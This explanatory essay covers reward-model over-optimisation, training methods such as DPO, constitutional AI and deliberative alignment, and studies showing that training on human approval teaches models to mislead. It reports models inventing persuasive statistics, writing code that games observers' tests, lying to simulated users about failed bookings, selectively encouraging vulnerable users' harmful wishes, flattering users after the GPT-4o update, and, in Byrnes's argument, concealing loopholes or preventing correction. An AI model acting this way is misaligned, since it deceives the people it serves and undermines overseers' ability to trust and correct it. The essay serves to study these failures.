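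Training against a reward model for too long makes answers worse, even as their scores keep rising. Researchers call this *over-optimisation*. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Measuring it properly would take an enormous number of human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a large reward model play the part of the humans. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, from which smaller reward models learned, and the researchers then optimised answers against the smaller models while keeping track of the gold score. They did this by reinforcement learning and by *best-of-n sampling*, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold scores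 followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The $\beta$ in these formulas is a fitted number unrelated to the penalty. Both curves rise, peak and fall. With made-up values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the gold score for best-of-n sampling peaks at 1.25 when $d = 2.5$, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers, and returns to zero at $d = 5$. The reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly and returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak. The researchers settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$, which is much better evidence than a curve fitted after all the results were known.

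True quality falls only if the relation between score and quality breaks down as answers become unusual. Random error alone would just make the gains smaller. Suppose a reward model's score is the true quality of an answer plus a random error with half as much variance. Choosing high-scoring answers then partly selects for lucky errors, so a gain of 3 in the score brings a true gain of only 2 on average. Gao and colleagues give length as an example of the breakdown. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and a policy trained against it will write answers that are far too long. They had seen this happen in other experiments. Yudkowsky's smiley faces are an extreme version of the same failure.

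Larger reward models and more comparisons both helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. A larger policy started with better answers and gained less, but it over-optimised about as much as a smaller one. The drift penalty stopped the policy earlier, but the gold score for a given amount of drift was the same with or without it. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

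Collecting fresh judgements during training is a more promising remedy. In an earlier experiment, Christiano and colleagues gathered all the comparisons at the start, and one agent learned to avoid losing points in Pong but not to score them, so it repeated the same rally endlessly. Gao and colleagues estimate from their formula that splitting the same total drift into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds $\beta d \log k$ to the gold score. With $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.3$ and $d = 10$, the gold score is 3.1 with one round and 7.3 with four. They didn't test this estimate, which assumes that each new reward model is as good as the last. If the estimate holds, it supports Hibbard's preference for a recogniser that keeps learning. His reason was that people would change, but the recogniser would also need to relearn because the policy changes.

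Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much drift a given amount of human data can support. They imagine each possible answer as a random draw from a bell curve, and comparisons as the only clue to which draws are high. With $M$ comparisons and a limit $K$ on the KL divergence, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}.$$

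The limit on drift should therefore grow with the logarithm of the data. A tighter limit wastes some of the information in the comparisons, and a looser one risks over-optimisation. The logarithm makes progress slow, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 1.4. In experiments across that range, with a 70-billion-parameter model in place of the humans, growth in proportion to $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99 per cent of the variation in the peak score of the smallest reward model. Growth in proportion to $M$ explained 57 per cent. Growth in proportion to $\log M$ did almost as well as the square root, so the exact form of the growth is less certain than its slowness. The fit remained good even when noise had flipped a third of the labels.

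None of these experiments used human judges, and Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers instead of training a policy. All of the experiments also treat the gold model as correct by definition. Gao and colleagues point out that this omits a further gap, between the label an observer gives and what she really wants. They also note that the models they studied couldn't deliberately manipulate a reward model, and they advise against extrapolating the curves to models that can.

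### Training without a separate reward model

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, removes the reward model by a piece of algebra. The formula for the best policy says how to get the policy from the rewards. Solving it for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + c(x),$$

where $c(x)$ depends on the prompt but not on the answer. A comparison depends only on the gap between two scores for the same prompt, so $c(x)$ cancels, and the probability that the observer prefers $y_1$ becomes

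$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\left[\log \frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\right]}}.$$

Developers can now adjust the policy itself until it predicts the observers' choices. Suppose $\beta = 0.5$ and training has doubled the probability of one answer and halved the probability of another. The policy then implies a two-thirds chance that the observer prefers the first answer. If she prefers it more often than that, training further raises its probability relative to the second's.

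The same people evaluate by the same standard as before, and only the method of training the policy on their choices has changed. In the usual form, they also finish before training begins, so nobody judges the new policy's answers. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that methods without a reward model can still over-optimise. As the policy moved further from its starting point, the share of comparisons it won (with GPT-4 as the judge) rose and then fell, and Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted the curve well. Correcting for length didn't fix the problem and may have made it worse. The error comes from learning from limited comparisons, which these methods still do.

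### Written principles in place of personal taste

Human judgements are slow and expensive to collect, and 40 contractors can't read the millions of answers that a large training run produces. In 2022 Anthropic proposed *constitutional AI*, a method in which a language model does much of the judging, using a list of principles written by people. A model first criticises and rewrites its own answers according to the principles, and a new model learns from the rewritten versions. Then a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits a given principle. These choices train a reward model, and the rest proceeds as in RLHF. In the original version, people still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness, and the AI supplied those for harmlessness.

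Judging by a public standard is close to what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend, but they wanted the people affected to negotiate the standard, and here a company writes it. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, much of which explains reasons. The company has Claude use it to write training examples and rank possible answers. Anybody can read the constitution and object to it, which nobody could do with the private judgements of 40 contractors. But a human observer now sees only a small sample of the answers rewarded under her principles.

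*Deliberative alignment*, which OpenAI described in December 2024, teaches the safety rules to the policy as well as giving them to the judge. A model receives a prompt together with the relevant rules, reasons in writing about how they apply, and answers. A judge model that also has the rules filters out poor responses. The developers then delete the rules from the prompts and train the policy on the remaining examples, so that it has to recall the rules and reason from them on its own. Next, they train the policy with reinforcement learning, using the judge to score answers against the rules. They withhold the policy's reasoning from the judge at this stage, because rewarding reasoning that looks good might teach the policy to hide its real reasons.

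A user might ask which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed, and a rule might permit safety warnings but forbid recipes. In plain RLHF, the model has to infer that distinction from scattered examples of which answers people liked. Under deliberative alignment, it can recall the rule and use it to determine that a warning is allowed.

Hibbard would have seen this as a version of Asimov's laws and repeated his objection that a machine able to apply laws well must already have good values. The objection is somewhat weaker now, because a model trained on human writing can often infer a rule's purpose, so the rule doesn't have to anticipate every case. But another trained model judges whether an answer complies, and if both models misread a rule in the same way, training will reinforce the mistake. A model could also understand a rule well enough to satisfy the judge without caring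 about what the rule protects.

### Rewards that a program can check

Some tasks can be scored without asking people for their opinions. Lambert contrasts the two poems about the goldfish with the question of who is president of the United States, which has a right answer. When a task has a right answer, a program can compare a model's answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run the model's code against a set of tests, and give a reward of 1 or 0. Developers call this *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*.

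Training on rewards that a program can check has become a large part of how laboratories teach models to reason. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained its R1-Zero model on such rewards, avoiding learned reward models because the model might exploit them during a long training run. For its main model, R1, it still used reward models of human preference on general questions, where no program can check the answer. The coding tasks that MacDiarmid and colleagues took from Anthropic's training also came with automatic tests. A current chatbot has therefore probably learned from tests of its code, written principles for its conduct and human choices about its tone.

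Flattery and fatigue don't affect a test, and if the check is exact, there is no learned score to over-optimise. But few checks are exact. Somebody has to write the tests, and the models that MacDiarmid and colleagues trained learned to cheat on theirs. The process still depends on human judgement, because a person decides beforehand what counts as success. The method also can't cover most of what Hibbard cared about, since no program can check whether an answer did somebody good. A model trained mostly on mathematics and code is trained mostly on goals that are only indirectly connected with human happiness.

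### A return to lifelong reward

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that AI has learned most of what it can from human data, and that the next agents will acquire superhuman abilities mainly by acting in the world and learning from the results. These agents would learn over years, from rewards based on measurements of the world instead of an observer's opinion of a proposed action.

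Silver and Sutton still give the user the final say, through a two-level scheme. If a user asks for help with her fitness, a neural network might combine her heart rate, sleep and daily steps into a reward, which the agent would learn to increase. From time to time she would say how satisfied she is, and this feedback would adjust the network. A small amount of human judgement could then guide a large amount of independent learning. In their example of a machine that makes paperclips, signs of human concern would lead to a change in its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. They acknowledge that perfect alignment is not guaranteed.

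This is closer to Hibbard's proposal than anything in current chatbots. Both levels keep learning for as long as the agent runs, and the evidence comes from the user's life rather than from text on a screen. But the old difficulties return. The agent can raise the step count by encouraging her to walk or by getting her to put the tracker on the dog. It can raise her satisfaction by making her fitter or by showing her pleasing charts. Between her reports, the reward function stays fixed and the agent optimises it as hard as it can, which is the situation Gao and colleagues measured. To keep the agent from exploiting the reward function, her feedback would have to arrive faster than the agent finds loopholes.

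*Experience Is More Than Reward*, an essay on a personal website, argues that Silver and Sutton leave out the hard part of their scheme. They don't explain which observations should become rewards, which signal should take priority when two conflict, or how the reward function can adapt without moving away from what the user meant.

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, makes a stronger objection in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He agrees that powerful AI will consist of reinforcement learning agents, but denies that Silver and Sutton know, even in outline, how to make such agents obey people or care about them. Developers usually watch for bad behaviour, adjust the reward and try again. Byrnes expects this approach to eventually fail catastrophically, because it depends on developers seeing the fault and being able to correct it,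 and a capable agent that gains from a loophole has reason to conceal it or prevent the correction. The paperclip example assumes that people become concerned early enough and that the machine hasn't learned to prevent this.

In a companion post, *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes argues that language models have made the problem look easier than it is. People can ask a chatbot for something in ordinary words and rely on what it learned from human writing to fill in the meaning. The reward function of an experience-based agent is code, which runs exactly as written. He also doubts that using AI systems to help supervise other AI systems would help much with agents of this kind. He may underrate Silver and Sutton's proposal, in which the reward function is itself a neural network and could presumably start from a language model. That would bring back some common sense, but also the over-optimisation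 of a learned score, by an agent with years to search for the score's errors.

A commenter on Byrnes's post tentatively argued that developers might have to solve reward hacking anyway, because an agent that cheats on its tasks won't reach extreme capabilities. The commenter cited cheating by two models released in 2025 as evidence. If this is right, commercial pressure will produce many of the tools that safety requires. The argument works for cheating that spoils the product, such as code that passes its tests and then crashes, but it is much weaker for cheating that pleases customers, because a company loses no sales when customers don't know they have been misled.

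### The methods compared

| Method | Observer | Signal | When it is given | What is optimised | Where manipulation can enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer design | Everyone the machine recognises as human | Agreement with its readings, and expressions of happiness | Throughout the machine's life | Long-term happiness, as the machine currently recognises it | Changing people's moods, beliefs or wishes, or the set of people who count |
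| RLHF | Mostly hired contractors | Choices between answers | In batches, mostly before release | The reward model's score, less a penalty for drift | Answers that look better than they are, and errors in the reward model |
| Direct preference optimisation | The same contractors | Choices between answers | Usually before training begins | The fit between the policy's probabilities and the choices | Answers in the data that look better than they are |
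| AI feedback | A model that applies principles people wrote | The model's choices between answers | During training | A score learned from those choices | Answers that mislead the judging model, and loopholes in the principles |
| Deliberative alignment | A judge model that has the safety rules | A score for following the rules | During training | The judge's score | Answers that only appear to follow the rules |
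| Checked rewards | A program, with tests that people wrote | Pass or fail | After each attempt in training | Passing the check | Exploiting or altering the tests |
| "Era of Experience" | The user, with measuring devices | Measurements and reports of satisfaction | Throughout the agent's life | A combination of measurements that her feedback adjusts | False measurements, and pleasing or changing the user |

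## Evidence that training on approval teaches models to mislead

If observers reward answers that only look good, RLHF should make a model's answers more convincing faster than it makes them more accurate. Researchers can test this on tasks where they know the right answer and the observers have to work it out. The test needs real people, because a wrong answer that gets a high score from a reward model might not convince a person.

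Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five AI assistants on four kinds of writing task in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. All five showed *sycophancy*, telling people what they want to hear rather than what is accurate or in their interests. In existing records of human preferences, the researchers found that people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. People and reward models both sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. Optimising answers for a reward model's score also sometimes made them less truthful.

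Sharma and colleagues concluded that human preferences were probably part of the cause. But we can't tell from a bias in the records how far training will amplify it, or whether the trained model will deceive people who are trying to catch its mistakes.

### More convincing or more correct

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured both correctness and approval before and after training. One of their models, based on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. They trained two versions, one using a reward model that imitated people's judgements of such arguments and the other using one that had learned from general comparisons of chatbots.

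Another 7-billion-parameter model wrote computer programs. In a pilot study, observers checked each program with two or three simple tests of their own, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests available. This reward correlated with human verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as the humans' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

Real people then judged the results. For the passages, Wen and colleagues hired 35 experienced readers, who could see the text and had three minutes per question. For the programs, they recruited 10 students who knew Python, gave them ten minutes each, and let them run the code. Both groups earned more money for correct verdicts, and neither knew which answers came from the trained model.

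| | Passages, reward model for this task | Passages, general reward model | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Observers' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that observers approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed. In the first column, observers ended up doing worse than chance. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's and still made more mistakes, so they hadn't become lazy.

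Before training, the question-answering model's errors were often easy to spot, for example because it started by defending one answer and ended up defending the other. After training, its arguments were consistent, and it invented statistics that observers found persuasive. Programs also became harder to read after training, so observers relied on tests, which the programs had become good at passing. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the observer wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the full set. The original model's program passed 58.3 per cent of the full set, but such programs typically failed the observer's first test.

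When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward had taught the models to mislead.

### The missing story

Part of the flaw was specific to this experiment. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code cut the passages to about a tenth of their average length before giving them to the model. For 86 to 88 per cent of questions, what remained didn't contain enough information to identify the right answer. The reward model didn't receive the passage at all. So the model usually couldn't learn to answer correctly, the reward model couldn't check whether its answers were right, and the only reliable way to get more reward was to give answers that sounded right.

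Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with the general reward model, but gave both models the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the full text accounts for most of the gain. Even then, the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return, which suggests it also depended on the older model or the way it answered.

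This is a serious objection to treating the numbers in the table as typical of RLHF, but Chandna and colleagues retested only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the human study. In the programming task, the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. Wen's team told them that limited information was part of the design, since human observers often have to judge without all the facts. That is true of many real tasks, although the paper never mentioned it. People did approve more wrong answers after this training. The experiment therefore shows what a model can learn when neither it nor its reward model has access to the truth, much like when an observer sees only part of what happens. It doesn't show that a model will mislead when correct answers would earn just as much reward.

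Micah Carroll, one of the critics, also helped write the paper about Bob and his conspiracy theories, so he takes manipulation seriously. He and his co-authors accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead. They add that this has already happened in a commercial product, as a result of feedback from users rather than hired observers.

### When the observer is also the user

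In ordinary RLHF, a model has no information about the contractor who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on contractors in general. Users reveal much more about themselves. They also rate answers for free, which makes their thumbs-up and thumbs-down attractive to companies as training data.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this kind of training using other language models to play the users and rate the answers. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training and behaved well in almost all of their scenarios. The training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimisation, learns from good or bad ratings of individual answers. After each round, the updated model held new conversations and was trained on the new ratings.

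| Conversation | What the simulated user rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a ticket | Hearing that the booking had worked, when the system had failed out of sight | To lie about the booking, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice on a risky choice | A good mood after making the harmful choice | To leave out the dangers |
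| Politics | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The researchers then made the therapy conversations more realistic by having most users reward sound advice and only 2 per cent reward encouragement of a harmful wish. The background descriptions of this small group suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The model learned to identify these users and encourage their harmful wishes, while it gave everybody else proper advice. Other differences between the groups also worked as cues, so the effect didn't depend on describing these users as gullible.

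Such targeting is hard to spot. If 2 per cent of users are vulnerable and a developer reads 50 of these conversations chosen at random, the chance that none involves a vulnerable user is $0.98^{50}$, or about 36 per cent, and the other conversations look fine. Standard tests didn't reveal the targeting either, as the model's scores for sycophancy and toxic language were no worse after training with this share of vulnerable users than before.

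Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they mixed general safety examples into the training, up to 75 per cent of the data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on the standard tests, which made it look safer than it was. Second, they had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best in every case. In the booking task, filtering stopped the model from lying about the ticket, but the model learned to discourage the booking instead, for instance by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

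The researchers also let a model trained on therapy conversations write out private reasoning before it answered. It almost always justified its harmful advice as being for the user's own good. The written reasoning may not be how the model arrived at its answers, but a developer who read it could easily be reassured.

All the results in this study come from simulated users, whose preferences the researchers had set up so that bad behaviour would be rewarded. We therefore can't tell from the experiments how many real people would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs. The experiments also didn't confirm the theoretical prediction that longer planning makes manipulation worse. Conversations of up to ten steps produced no clear increase in harm over conversations of one or two, though training became unstable at that length.

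### The GPT-4o update

The best-known evidence from real users comes from an update to GPT-4o, then the model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI finished releasing on Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday, the company could see that something was wrong with the model's behaviour. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

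OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company had also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably added to the sycophancy.

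A small change in weighting can have this effect. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, and user ratings score the flattering answer 2 points above the frank one. If user ratings have a weight of $w$ and the main signal has the rest, flattery wins when

$$2w > 1 - w, \qquad \text{that is, when } w > \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

At a weight of 0.3 the model learns to be frank, and at 0.4 it learns to flatter.

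OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. The model did well on the standard tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up ratings, so the trial was bound to favour a model that had learned to earn them. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

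The company changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process and said that behaviour problems could block a release even when the measurements looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some new versions early and to give more weight to hands-on testing.

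In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Hibbard had made the same change to his own proposal in 2005. The episode supports the critics' claim that rewarding people's approval can teach a machine to please them at their expense. But OpenAI changed several things at once, so its account doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

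### How sycophantic current models are

Whether training on approval teaches models to mislead depends on the measure. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses three: how often a model gives up a correct answer under pressure, how often it echoes the user's opinions, and how often it goes too far in protecting the user's self-image. A model can do the last without saying anything false, for example by assuring a man that he was right to stop speaking to his sister.

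In a much-cited result, Laban and colleagues found that asking "are you sure?" changed a model's answer 46 per cent of the time, averaged over ten models and seven tasks. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), which cites the figure, also warns that rates vary substantially with details such as whether the user makes a statement or asks a question. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues point out in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) that researchers have generally not checked whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic. Rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

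Comparisons within a single study are safer. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) reports results for 17 models, with sycophancy rates of 40 per cent for the Mistral family, 35 for Qwen, 30 for Gemma, 12 for GPT and 11 for Gemini. Among the 12 models with a public capability score, the more capable ones were less sycophantic. Early work by Perez and colleagues found the reverse, with larger models more often repeating the user's preferred answer. One possible explanation is that companies with the strongest models now train against sycophancy.

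For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, Anthropic sampled a million of users' conversations with Claude from March and April 2026 and picked out those in which people wanted personal advice. It used an automatic classifier to check these for sycophancy, based on signs such as whether Claude pushed back, kept its position when challenged and praised ideas only as much as they deserved. In the passage that Willison (2026) quotes, the classifier found sycophancy in 9 per cent of these conversations overall, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality.

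It is still unclear how much of this comes from rewarding approval. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. Models that had only been pretrained on text rarely dropped an answer because a user objected. Every version with later training did so to some extent, and when the objection named an alternative answer, most of these models gave up firmly held answers as often as weakly held ones. This is consistent with approval training being the cause, but later training usually starts with imitation of sample answers, before any observer compares answers. The paper also found a second kind of sycophancy with a different origin. Preference data may therefore strengthen a habit that models have already picked up elsewhere.

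### What flattery does to the people who rate it

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) suggests that people don't mark sycophancy down once they have experienced it, which makes it a more serious problem. The paper reports that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50 per cent more often than other people did, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone. Two experiments with 1,604 participants tested the effects of sycophancy, one of them through live conversations about a real conflict in the participant's life. Sycophantic answers made participants less inclined to behave considerately towards others, but participants rated these answers as better, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again.

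These were real people, and they would have rewarded the model that served them worse. Anthropic found something similar in an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude. In rare cases the conversations undermined a user's ability to make decisions, and The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* reports that the affected users at first rated those conversations positively. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites a study by Moore and colleagues that found high rates of sycophantic messages in the chat records of people who had suffered psychological harm. Such records alone can't show whether the sycophancy caused the harm.

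### How well models can persuade

A model might win approval more subtly than by flattery if it convinces an observer that a bad answer is good, and recent models have the skill to do it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held text conversations with either an AI system or a human persuader. In the first three, the persuader tried to change the person's mind about a question of British policy, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after.

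The strongest human opponents were 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. They moved people's opinions 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters. After 43 of the debaters had practised against the AI and seen what it would have written in their place, the AI still moved opinions 4.1 points further than they did.

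The AI's lead disappeared only when the researchers made it write at human speed and length. Normally it answered almost instantly with 294 words, whereas a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. It made about 37 factual claims in an average conversation, and slowing it down cut this to about 12. The number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did, and people were hardly more likely to suspect it of lying when more of its claims were false.

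In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with professional fundraisers. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence.

None of this shows that the models try to persuade their observers. The researchers told them to persuade and which strategy to use, and the participants' decisions weren't used in training. In Wen's experiment, nobody told the models to persuade and training rewarded them for sounding right, but the models were small. A developer who trained a modern model on a similarly flawed reward would give a model that is already good at persuading people a reason to do it. An observer with three minutes to check an answer would also struggle against a system that persuades people by making more claims than they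 can examine.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about four and a half months later.

### Remedies

The most obvious remedy is to give observers more information. The experiment by Chandna and colleagues supports this, since accuracy rose to 72 per cent once the reward model could read the passage. But the policy received the passage too, so the gain can't be attributed to the reward model alone. When observers can't read everything, other models may be able to help. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had two models argue for opposite answers to questions about a story that the human judge couldn't read.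 Judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without help. Wen and colleagues note that researchers have seldom tested such aids on errors that a model has learned to make convincing.

Another remedy is to delay the judgement until the observer knows how things turned out. In 2025, Kaiqu Liang and colleagues tried a version of this by showing the observer, before asking for a rating, a simulation of what would probably follow from the advice. For example, the simulation might show that a recommended product lacked a feature the buyer needed. In tests on shopping, restaurants and courses, this produced more useful advice than standard RLHF, and people who tried the resulting assistants also did better with them. The feedback used in training was simulated.

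The fading that Hackenburg and colleagues measured is another reason to delay ratings, because a rating given months later would reflect only about a seventh of the original persuasive effect. Delay helps much less with harms that people never discover, such as a hidden stain. It can even make things worse when the influence lasts, as it did with Bob, who would by then be grateful for the conspiracy theories.

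Developers can also train directly against flattery. Anthropic did this for personal advice in Claude Opus 4.7, which was sycophantic in conversations about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. Sycophancy fell on other subjects too. This is a much better result than Williams and colleagues got from mixing in safety data, perhaps because their data was general and their simulated users kept rewarding the harmful behaviour throughout. Their experiment is still a reason to be cautious about Anthropic's figure, because their model's test scores improved while its treatment of vulnerable users hardly did. Anthropic's figure measures how often Claude gives sycophantic advice about relationships, not how people say those relationships are going a year later.
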